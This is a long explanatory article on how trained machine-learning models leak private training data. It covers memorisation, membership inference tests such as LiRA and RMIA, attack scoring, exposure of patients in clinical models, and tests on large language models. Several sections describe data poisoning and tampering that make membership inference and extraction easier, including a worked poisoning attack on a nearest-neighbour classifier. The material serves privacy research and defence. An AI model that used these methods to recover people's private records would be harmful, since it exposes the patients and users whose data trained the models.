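# Recovering private training data from AI models, and how poisoning and tampering enable it

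## What a trained model can reveal, and how leaks are measured

Machine-learning models are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A hospital may train one on past admissions to predict which patients will return, and an email provider may train one on its users' messages to suggest the end of a sentence. A trained model often retains traces of particular records as well as the general patterns it is meant to learn, and people who can use the model can sometimes recover these traces. Research on these leaks developed largely separately from research on sabotage, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model. The two subjects have since converged, because an attacker who can do this can often extract more private information from the model.

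### How training works, and why models memorise

Most current models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. To train a network, a program runs a small batch of examples through it, compares the outputs with the right answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Training often takes many epochs, or full passes through the dataset, so a single medical record can affect the weights dozens of times.

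The measure of error is the loss. A model that sorts X-rays outputs a probability for each diagnosis, and the probability on a given answer is the model's confidence in it. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer:

loss = −ln p(correct answer)

The loss is 0.01 if the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 99%, and 2.3 if it gives it 10%. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss on each token is calculated the same way, and the loss on a passage is the average over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training examples in particular, so an unusually low loss on a record is a hint that the training data contained it.

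Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most take a base model that someone else has trained on a huge general collection of text or images, and train it further on a smaller dataset of their own, such as clinical notes or customer emails. This further training is called fine-tuning, and its data are often private. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how much of such data a model retains word for word. They fine-tuned base models on a million short passages for a single epoch, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded passages that the base model could already recite. For Pythia-1.4B, an openly published model with 1.4 billion weights, the share of passages memorised ranged from 0.015% (about 150 in a million) on general web text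 to 4.6% (about 46,000 in a million) on the Enron emails, a public archive of a collapsed energy company's correspondence. The share also grew with the size of the model. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in weights multiplied it by between two and a half and seven, depending on the dataset.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *The Secret Sharer* that a model can memorise training data before overtraining, the stage at which it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, trained a small network on the text, and stopped before overtraining began. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number, even though it had far too few weights to store the whole dataset by rote. Of the remedies they tried, only differential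 privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the trained model, eliminated the memorisation completely.

Why would a learning procedure keep something so useless? *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers an explanation from the shape of real data, which contain a long tail of rare cases. If a dataset holds one patient with a rare disease, a model has to retain that patient's record to do well on the next such patient. Nothing in the data distinguishes this useful rarity from a typing error, so the model retains both. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea with a definition that compares training with and without a record:

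memorisation of a record = P(correct label, trained with it) − P(correct label, trained without it)

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" measured memorisation by training 2,000 models on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and comparing the models that had a given image with those that lacked it. For about 32% of the images, including the image in training raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Training without these images lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The gap is modest, but it suggests that a defence which prevents memorisation will also reduce accuracy somewhat.

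For text, repetition matters as well as rarity. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models whose training data differed only in some inserted passages, biographies and test questions, each of which appeared up to 256 times. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and larger models needed fewer copies. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of having memorized them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) explains that repeated text needs many copies because training on the rest of the data causes the model to forget it, which happens less with rare text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates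 the total capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight, or some 450 megabytes for a billion weights. That is much smaller than a modern training corpus but enough to hold a great many medical records.

Image generators may follow a different pattern. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) finds that diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, tend to memorize typical training examples more than unusual ones.

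### Four kinds of leak

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a company trains a model on the records of participants in a cancer drug trial, anyone who can show that a colleague's record was in the training data learns the colleague's diagnosis.

Attribute inference means using a model to learn an unknown field of a training record whose other fields are known. For example, an employer who knows an employee's answers to the harmless questions in a workplace survey might use a model trained on the responses to work out their answer about drinking.

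In property inference, the attacker learns a fact about the training set as a whole, which can be confidential even if no individual's data is exposed. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a language model on conversations between doctors and patients. An outsider might use the model to estimate the share of patients with HIV.

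Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text or images from its training data, as when a predictive keyboard completes one customer's sentence with another customer's card number. This is different from copying a model by querying it many times, which is also called "model extraction" and is the subject of *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

Membership inference reveals the least of these and is tested the most. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) explains why. An attacker who can recover a record, or a field of it, can also tell that some records were in the training data, so a model that withstands every membership test should also withstand attribute inference and extraction. The argument does not apply to property inference, because a model can reveal what share of patients have HIV without exposing any individual patient. Even for single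 records, it holds only when the attackers being compared have the same knowledge. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of formal definitions of these attacks, shows that resistance to an ordinary membership test does not in general guarantee resistance to an attacker who has every training record but one and tries to recover the last.

### What the attacker can do

Black-box access, the minimum an attacker needs, means being able to send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as any customer of an online service can. The outputs vary in detail, since some services return a probability for every possible answer and others return only the top answer. White-box access means being able to read the model's weights. Anyone can get it by downloading an openly published model or taking apart an app that runs its model on the phone. Some attackers have an intermediate level of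 access. For example, an attacker may only be able to query a model but know which public base model its owner fine-tuned.

Other attackers act before training is over. Some can add training data, perhaps by posting a web page that a crawler will collect or by belonging to a group of hospitals that pool their records. Adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. An attacker who supplies the base model or the training code has even more power. Malicious training code, which the victim runs voluntarily, can hide training data in the finished model so that the attacker can recover it.

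*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists the capability each attack requires. Such lists help defenders decide which attackers to worry about, but they can understate what is possible because they are based on what researchers have demonstrated. For example, the guide lists property inference as requiring access to a model's internals, but *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes earlier work that estimated properties of the training data from the text a fine-tuned model generates.

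### No privacy without integrity

In computer security, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity means that they cannot alter it. Tramèr and colleagues start from an old rule of the field, that there is no privacy without integrity. The padding-oracle attack in cryptography shows how the ability to alter data can let an attacker read it.

Many encryption schemes scramble a message in blocks of fixed length, and the sender fills up the last block with padding in a prescribed format. The receiving server decrypts the message and checks the padding. Some servers returned an error when the padding was wrong, and an eavesdropper could use those errors to recover the message without the key. In a common scheme called cipher block chaining, changing one byte of a scrambled block changes the corresponding byte of the next block in the same way after decryption. The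 eavesdropper could therefore alter a byte of an intercepted message, send the message to the server, and try different alterations until no error came back. This took at most about 256 attempts, and simple arithmetic on the successful alteration then gave the original byte. Recovering a 16-byte block took at most about 4,096 attempts.

Serge Vaudenay published this attack in 2002. Black and Urtubia then showed, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, that similar attacks are pervasive where nothing guarantees the integrity of the encrypted text. They argued for encryption with built-in authentication, which lets a server reject an altered message before decrypting it.

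A training set with many contributors has the same weakness, because anyone who can add to it can change how the model responds to other people's records, then query the model and observe the difference. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite several studies in which poisoning made membership inference easier. Tampering does not worsen every leak. They also cite a case in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in a model, made the model harder to copy.

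### The guessing game

Cryptographers define security through games between an attacker and a referee, and privacy researchers have borrowed the method. Tramèr and colleagues use the following version.

1. The referee draws a training set at random and secretly picks one target from a list of possibilities that the attacker also has.
2. The referee trains a model on the training set together with the target.
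3. The attacker queries the model.
4. The attacker names one possibility from the list, and wins if it is the target.

The choice of list determines which leak the game measures.

| Leak | Possibilities on the list |
|---|---|
| Membership | The person's record, or no record at all |
| Attribute | Versions of the person's record that differ only in the unknown field |
| Extraction | Every value the secret could take, such as all one million six-digit codes |
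| Property | Two populations from which the whole training set might come, say one with 5% HIV patients and one with 10% |

Property inference needs a small change to the rules, which Salem and colleagues set out. The referee chooses between populations and draws all the training data from the chosen one, and no single record is the target.

With poisoning, the attacker also gives the referee some records of their own before training begins, and the referee trains the model on these together with the rest of the data. After that, the attacker can only query the model, as before.

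The attacker chooses the extra records so that the target's presence in the training data changes the model's output as much as possible. Simply adding copies of the target works poorly, because the model then memorises the target whether or not the original was present, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. With a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, better-chosen records can reveal the target's presence in one query. Suppose the classifier labels a record by a majority vote among the three most similar training records, and the target's true label is "ill". The attacker contributes two copies of the target, one labelled "ill" and one "healthy", and a third record that is almost identical and labelled "healthy". If the target is in the training data, the three nearest records are the target and its two copies, and the vote is two to one for "ill". If it is absent, the near-copy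 takes the third place and the vote is two to one for "healthy".

Tramèr and colleagues prove that the attack works for any odd number of neighbours, provided no other training record lies as close to the target. They also prove that for some records, an attacker without the extra data could do no better than guess at random. Neural networks have no equivalent tie-break, and attacks on them aim only to widen the difference the target record makes.

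The game also doesn't specify who chooses the target. If a referee picks at random, the game measures the risk to the average person, but if the attacker picks, it measures the risk to the most exposed person, who is often unusual. A model can do well on the random version even when the one patient with a rare disease in its training data is easy to identify.

### Scoring an attack

Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people against a model whose training data included 1,000 of them. The true-positive rate is the share of the 1,000 members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of the 99,000 non-members that it wrongly flags. With a true-positive rate of 10%, the attack flags 100 members. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 99 non-members, so about 50% of the people it flags are members. If the false-positive rate is 1%, it flags the same 100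 members but also 990 non-members. Only about 9% of the people it flags are then members, so being flagged is weak evidence that any one person was in the training data.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue that testers should fix a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and report the true-positive rate there. Most earlier work had reported average accuracy, and they use two hypothetical attacks to show what that measure hides. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first seriously harms the privacy of a few people, while the second is practically useless.

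Real attacks have this problem too. The simplest membership test labels every record whose loss falls below some threshold a member. Against an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, it reached 60% accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Its accuracy came from records with very high loss, which were reliably non-members.

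Another common measure is the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, with 0.5 for pure guessing. It averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, including those above 50%, which no attacker would accept. An attack that exposes 0.1% of users with certainty has an AUC barely above 0.5. Measuring low false-positive rates takes a lot of data, however. With 1,000 known non-members, a rate of 0.1% depends on a single non-member wrongly labeled a member.

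For attribute inference the score needs a baseline. If 75% of patients do not smoke, a guesser who has never touched the model and always answers "non-smoker" is right 75% of the time. Salem and colleagues use a measure called advantage:

advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An attack that is correct for 80% of these patients has an advantage of only 0.2, which reflects its success more accurately than the 80% figure does.

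Secrets with many possible values call for a finer measure, since a model can bring an attacker close to the answer without giving it outright. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues plant a canary, a made-up secret such as a random number, in the training data. After training they rank every value the secret could have taken by the probability the model gives it, and look up the place of the true one. The canary's exposure, in bits, is

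exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

A six-digit secret has a million possible values, and log₂ of a million is 19.9. If the true value ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. An attacker who tries the values in order of rank needs 1,000 attempts, while blind guessing would take about 500,000 on average. A secret ranked first has the maximum exposure of 19.9 bits, and one that had no effect on the model typically has an exposure of around 1 bit.

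Researchers still use the formula to test fine-tuned models, but *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) cautions that the values depend on the set of candidates, which matters when comparing tests. Carlini and colleagues also planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's sentence-completion tool for email, and even a canary repeated 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits. Some of those canaries contained three random words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 words would allow a trillion possible phrases, and 10 bits of exposure would leave an attacker about a billion to try.

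## Testing whether a record was in the training data

To test whether a classifier was trained on a particular X-ray, a tester needs the X-ray, its correct diagnosis, and the probability that the model gives to that diagnosis. A high probability suggests that the X-ray was in the training data. The main tests differ in what they compare the probability with to decide whether it is high enough.

### One threshold for every record

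The simplest test, the loss threshold, treats a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low enough.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out how such tests depend on overfitting. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the tester calls a record a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. The true-positive rate is then the model's accuracy on its training data and the false-positive rate is its accuracy on new data, so

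true-positive rate − false-positive rate = training accuracy − test accuracy

The right-hand side of the equation measures overfitting, so overfitting alone is enough to leak membership. The leak can be weak, however. If a model predicts correctly for all of its training records and 90% of new ones, the test flags every member but also 90% of non-members.

Even a strict loss threshold is an unreliable test of membership. Carlini and colleagues found that only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members of the training set. A single threshold doesn't account for differences between images. An ordinary photograph of a ship has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a strange one may keep a fairly high loss even after training.

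### Learning the signs from reference models

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) had already proposed a more elaborate method. A tester cannot see the target model's training data, but can train imitations of the target, called reference models or shadow models, on their own data.

1. Collect data similar to the target's and train several reference models on it, holding some records back from each.
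2. Query each reference model with its own training records and with the held-back ones, and label the outputs "in" and "out".
3. For each class, such as each diagnosis, train a second classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs.
4. Query the target with the record and give the output to that classifier.

The membership score for a record x with correct class y is g(f(x), y), where f(x) is the target's list of probabilities for x and g is the second classifier. The method learns its decision rule from records whose membership is known, instead of using a guessed threshold, and it allows for some classes being harder than others.

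The reference-model method does not account for differences between records of the same class, which severely limits it. Carlini and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold found no members and the reference-model method found only 0.3% of them. The two methods had almost the same average accuracy.

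### A separate test for each record

Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) uses reference models to estimate how the target model would behave on a particular record with and without training on it.

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a pool of data that contains the record, so that half of the models train on it. The same models then serve for every record in the pool.
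2. Turn each model's confidence p in the correct answer into a score, ln(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and this formula, the logit, spreads them into something close to a bell curve.
3. Calculate the mean μ and variance σ² of the scores, separately for the models that trained on the record ("in") and those that did not ("out").
4. Query the target, calculate its score s, and compare the heights of the two bell curves at s:

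likelihood ratio = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

Suppose the scores centre on 6 with the record and on 3 without it, both with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. These centres correspond to confidences of about 99.8% and 95.3%. The target's confidence is 99.6%, a score of 5.5, which is 0.5 spreads from the first centre and 2.5 from the second. The height of a bell curve falls with distance d as e^(−d²/2), so

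likelihood ratio = e^(−0.125) / e^(−3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

The observed score is about 20 times more likely if the target trained on the record. If half of the people under test are members, this makes the probability of membership about 95%. If only one in 100 is a member, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 20:99, a probability of 17%. To hold the false-positive rate for this record at 0.1%, the tester would need a score of about 6.1, which 46% of the models trained on the record would exceed.

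For an easier record, the scores might centre on 6 in both cases. A score of 5.5 would then give a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. A loss threshold would treat the two records identically, because the target model has the same loss on both.

With 256 reference models, LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The basic loss test with a separate threshold for each record found only 1.7%. Rescaling the scores and fitting bell curves raised this to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies of each image, which the target model had also seen in training, raised it to 8.4%. The curves matter because a tester who only counts how many of N reference models score higher cannot measure a false-positive rate below 1/N.

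The full version takes a lot of computation because the attacker must train new models after choosing a victim. An "offline" variant uses only models that never saw the record and calculates how often one of them would score as high as the target, which is about 0.6% of the time in the example. Access to the target's weights would add little to either version. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that black-box tests are nearly as effective as white-box ones because the final loss is the best single predictor of membership.

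### A cheaper test

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced RMIA (robust membership inference attack), a test that needs less computation than earlier ones. It compares the model's output on the record with its outputs on other records, as well as with other models' outputs on the same record.

1. Divide the target's confidence on the record x by the average confidence of the reference models on it.
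2. Do the same for many comparison records z from the same population.
3. For each comparison record, calculate

LR(x, z) = [p_target(x) / p_reference(x)] / [p_target(z) / p_reference(z)]

4. The membership score is the share of comparison records for which LR is at least γ, a number equal to 1 or slightly larger. Call x a member if this share reaches a threshold β.

Suppose the target's confidence on a patient's X-ray is 0.95 and the reference average is 0.60, a ratio of 1.58. For a comparison X-ray, the figures are 0.90 and 0.88, a ratio of 1.02. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an LR of 1.55, so the patient's X-ray passes this comparison. When γ is 1, the expected false-positive rate is 1 − β, so a tester who wants a rate of 0.1% requires the X-ray to pass 99.9% of its comparisons.

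LiRA needs many models because it estimates a mean and a spread for every record, whereas RMIA needs only an average. RMIA's comparison records also correct for general differences between the target and the reference models. If the target trained for longer and is more confident about everything, the ratios for the tested record x and the comparison record z both rise, and much of the effect cancels.

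RMIA's gain over LiRA is largest when the tester has few reference models, as Zarifzadeh and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show. With one reference model, both tests are offline, meaning neither uses models trained on the record being tested. With four, only LiRA uses such models, which gives it an advantage. With 254, both tests use them.

| Reference models | AUC, LiRA | AUC, RMIA | Members found at a 0.01% false-positive rate, LiRA | Members found at a 0.01% false-positive rate, RMIA |
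|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 254 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Carlini and colleagues reported that offline LiRA found at most a fifth fewer members than the full version at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But Zarifzadeh and colleagues got much weaker results when they ran the published code, as others had before them. A low score from offline LiRA is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

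### When the reference models mislead

Even full LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64 reference models, because a handful of scores gives a poor estimate of their spread. Carlini and colleagues found that with so few models, it works better to estimate one spread from all the records and the means separately for each record.

LiRA's performance also depends on the source of the reference models' training data. In an experiment with a larger image collection, LiRA worked just as well when the reference models and the target had no training images in common, provided the images came from the same sources. When they came from different sources, it found fewer members at low false-positive rates. Its AUC rose, however, so judging by AUC alone would have wrongly suggested that the mismatch helped. Carlini and colleagues could not explain the rise.

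Against one published image classifier, guessing the wrong network design weakened the attack less than guessing wrong about how the target's owner had altered images during training, for instance by mirroring or shifting them. Switching to reference models of a different size lowered the true-positive rate from 5% to 4%.

The choice of non-members can also distort the result. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models with non-members from a different image collection, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, even with 127 reference models. RMIA performed much better. An attacker who searches through huge numbers of candidate records routinely encounters such non-members, since most of the records are unlike anything in the training data.

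### Tests that see only the label

Some services return only the top answer, with no probabilities. Yeom and colleagues' simplest test still works on these services because it checks only whether the answer is right. A better test measures how stable the answer is when the input changes slightly. Training on an image tends to make the model's label for it more stable, so the tester makes many copies of the image, adds a little random noise to each, and counts how often the label stays the same. The count is a rough substitute for the missing confidence score.

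Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, tried this with 30 noisy copies of each photograph on models that estimate age, gender and race from faces. The AUC was 0.69 for the age model, 0.57 for gender and 0.60 for race. Hiding the confidence scores therefore weakens the test, and the attacker needs about 30 queries instead of one, but it does not remove the signal. It is less clear whether label-only tests can identify anyone with confidence. Carlini and colleagues left open how these tests perform at low false-positive rates, which an AUC does not measure separately.

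### Which records are most exposed

In LiRA's terms, a record is exposed when its two bell curves lie far apart. This tends to happen with rare cases that a model has to memorise, and much less often with a typical chest X-ray.

Carlini and colleagues checked this by adding 1,000 odd images at a time to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. They measured the separation of the curves as

separation = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

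which is 1.5 in the worked example. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images had separations close to 0. Correctly labelled images from another collection scored somewhat higher, and images with random, mostly wrong labels scored highest of all. A model has no way to predict a wrong label except by having seen it, so a clerical error in a patient's file can make that patient easier to find.

Overfitting generally widens the gap between the curves, but it doesn't reliably show who is at risk. Carlini and colleagues found two models with the same difference between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. More accurate models also tended to leak more. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* suggests a better indicator, the ratio of test loss to training loss, which closely tracks LiRA's success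 and can be calculated without running an attack. The ratio could alert a model's owner to a problem, but because it compares two averages, it cannot show which patients are affected.

### Clinical models, patient by patient

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to individual patients in seven clinical datasets. These covered chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, taking care to prevent overfitting. They then compared the scores of the models that had trained on a record with the scores of those that had not:

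AUC for one record = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

The record in the worked example has an AUC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.98, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Each patient's score is the highest score among their records, since finding even one record shows that the patient was in the data.

Across all patients, the attack did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a few patients for whom it was almost always right. In the Technical University of Munich's announcement of the study (TUM, 2026), first author Moritz Knolle said that earlier assessments "have only ever measured the average risk across all patients". The paper, however, credits earlier work with noticing that the risk is uneven, but argues that the usual remedy, reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, still hides the worst cases if the tester pools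 all the records.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, the attack did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for anyone when it targeted the smallest network. It reached that level for about one in ten people, the largest share for any network, when it targeted a big network that had first trained on 14 million everyday images. That network was also much better at diagnosis. The dataset does not identify patients, so the researchers counted each photograph as a separate person. Chest X-rays showed the same trend, but the attacks were less successful.

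Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 near-perfect, which is generous for an attacker who needs to be sure. If the scores for records in and out of the training data form two bell curves with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a true-positive rate of only about 22% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, though that is still about 220 times better than guessing.

Some groups of patients were more exposed than others. Among the most vulnerable 1% of emergency-department records, those of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common than in the dataset as a whole. Records of Black patients were 31% more common, and those of cancer patients 18%. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, even though the models had learned only to rate breast density and never received the tumour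 findings. Small groups tended to be over-represented, but the correlation with group size was weak to moderate, so rarity only partly explains the differences.

An attacker may not need the full record. Some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, or one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records also shifts the model's predictions on that patient's later, unseen records, even when the patient's health has changed. The paper focuses mainly on misdiagnosis, since a model that responds to the patient rather than the disease may miss a new illness.

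Tests can also mislead if they ignore the link between a patient's records. In early experiments, Knolle and colleagues assigned records to the training sets individually rather than by patient. Models that were supposed to exclude a patient had often trained on another of that patient's images, so the test underestimated the risk.

Knolle and colleagues also used RMIA to attack two openly published chest X-ray models, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. They needed no specialised hardware and only one reference model, which others had already trained on a third collection of X-rays. But the members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the test may have picked up differences between the hospitals as well as traces of training. The figures are therefore not a clean measure of memorisation, though a real attacker would often face the same mixture of signals.

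### Several models from one dataset

Organisations often use one dataset for several models. A clinic might train one model to diagnose skin lesions and another to estimate patients' ages from the same photographs. Huang and colleagues studied what an attacker gains by querying all of these models. The attacker must know that the models share a dataset, which public documentation often reveals.

If the models leak independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two models that each multiply the odds of membership by 20 together multiply them by 400, which raises a one-in-100 chance of membership to about 80%. In practice the leaks overlap. For two equally leaky models whose leaks have a correlation of ρ, Huang and colleagues derive an amplification factor of 2 / (1 + ρ), which is 2 for uncorrelated leaks and 1 for identical ones.

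The attack trains five reference models for each task, collects the confidence, loss or error from every model, and gives the combined list to a single classifier. On about 23,000 face photographs, with separate models for age, gender and race, the AUC rose from 0.79 for the best single model to 0.93 for all three. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 18.4%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of training records it identified rose only from 5% to about 10%.

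On 10,015 images of skin lesions, using three models together raised the membership test's AUC from 0.83 to 0.89. The age model alone gave an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, and would have passed a separate audit. The gain was similar for language models fine-tuned on a shared set of blog posts.

Models for dissimilar tasks added the most. Starting from a model that classified celebrities' gender, adding one that detected big noses raised the AUC by 0.16, while adding one that detected hats raised it by only 0.02. The evidence that using more models helps is weaker. The AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.78 as Huang and colleagues went from three models to six, but the same three tasks had given an AUC of 0.73 in their main experiment. That difference between runs is larger than the gain from any single extra model.

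A single network trained on all three face tasks leaked less than three separate networks, with a combined AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.96. The single network also performed worse, with accuracy on race falling from 75% to 62%.

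## Running the membership test on large language models

A publisher who suspects that a language model was trained on one of its novels can check whether the model's loss on the text is suspiciously low, as with an X-ray classifier. The signal is usually much weaker for large language models, because the training set may contain trillions of tokens and training often makes only one pass over them, so a single text barely changes the weights. Most testers also cannot afford to train even one comparable model to use as a reference.

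Membership is also less clearly defined. A developer may remove a novel from the training data but leave in forum discussions that quote it at length, and a test may then flag the novel. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) describes proposals to count a text as a member if the training data contain anything close enough to it, such as a passage that shares a run of seven tokens. Under a wider definition, fewer positive results are wrong, but a positive result may mean only that the training data contained something similar to the text.

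### The common scores

*(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) lists the usual ways of combining the probability p that a model gives each token into one score for the whole text.

| Score | Calculation | Sign of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average of −ln p over all tokens | Low |
| Zlib | Loss, adjusted for the text's length after compression with the program zlib | Low |
| Reference | Reference model's loss minus the target's loss | High |
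| Min-K% | Average of ln p over the K% least probable tokens | High (near 0) |
| Min-K%++ | The same, after adjusting each ln p for the mean and spread of the model's predictions at that position | High |

Suppose eight of a sentence's ten tokens have a loss of 0.5, while a surname and a drug name have losses of 4 and 6. The average loss is 1.4, and if a reference model's loss is 1.9, the reference score is 0.5. Min-K% with K set to 20 uses only the surname and the drug name, for a score of −5. It leaves out the common words because they are easy to predict in any text, whereas an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability. The zlib score corrects for repetitive text, which has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

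Min-K% is better at ruling texts out than at identifying members. When Tao and Shokri averaged only the lowest of their own token scores, the AUC was higher than when they averaged all of them, but the test found fewer members at low false-positive rates.

### Early results that misled

People testing published models rarely had a list of the training data, so many used dates to guess which texts were in it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight earlier benchmarks, or shared test sets, four of which separate members from non-members by date. The best known, WikiMIA, took its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023.

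Attacks on benchmarks of this kind reached AUCs of about 0.8, according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). But an article from 2023 mentions people and events that no article from 2016 could, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting any trace of training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed this in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). Their "blind" classifiers used only the texts, not the model, and still outperformed the best reported attacks on several benchmarks.

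*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by shuffling passages from one public collection, the Pile, before dividing them into members and non-members. The AUC fell to about 0.5, according to *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026). Shi and colleagues point out that the benchmark accepted non-members even if up to 80% of their 13-token runs also appeared in the training data. Some "non-members" may therefore have been close copies of members, which could have made the attacks look too weak.

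Shi and colleagues built their own benchmark with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. They matched members and non-members in vocabulary, and in date and quality where they could, and lowered the limit on overlap to 20%. A blind classifier scored an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The best two of 18 attacks, one of them the simple zlib score, averaged 0.68. Plain loss averaged 0.65, Min-K% 0.66 and Min-K%++ 0.56. Much of the success came from curated maths problems, which were far easier to detect than other texts. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, more than twice the best attacks' margin over guessing.

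### A strong attack at scale

To test whether weak results came from weak tests, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of the GPT-2 design, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They attacked them with LiRA, which compares a target with models trained with and without each record. For each experiment, they took a pool of passages from C4, a public collection of web text, and trained every model on a random half. The largest pool held 100 million passages, about a thousand times more than in earlier studies. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

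They first trained each model for one pass over about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size.

| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues expected roughly equal results because the data grew in proportion to the model, and they could not fully explain the jumps. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million passages, larger models leaked steadily more. The AUC for the 140-million-weight model peaked at 0.753 with about a million training passages and was below 0.7 for the smallest and largest training sets.

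Extra passes over the training data clearly raised the attack's AUC. Against a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. Against the 140-million-weight model, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones.

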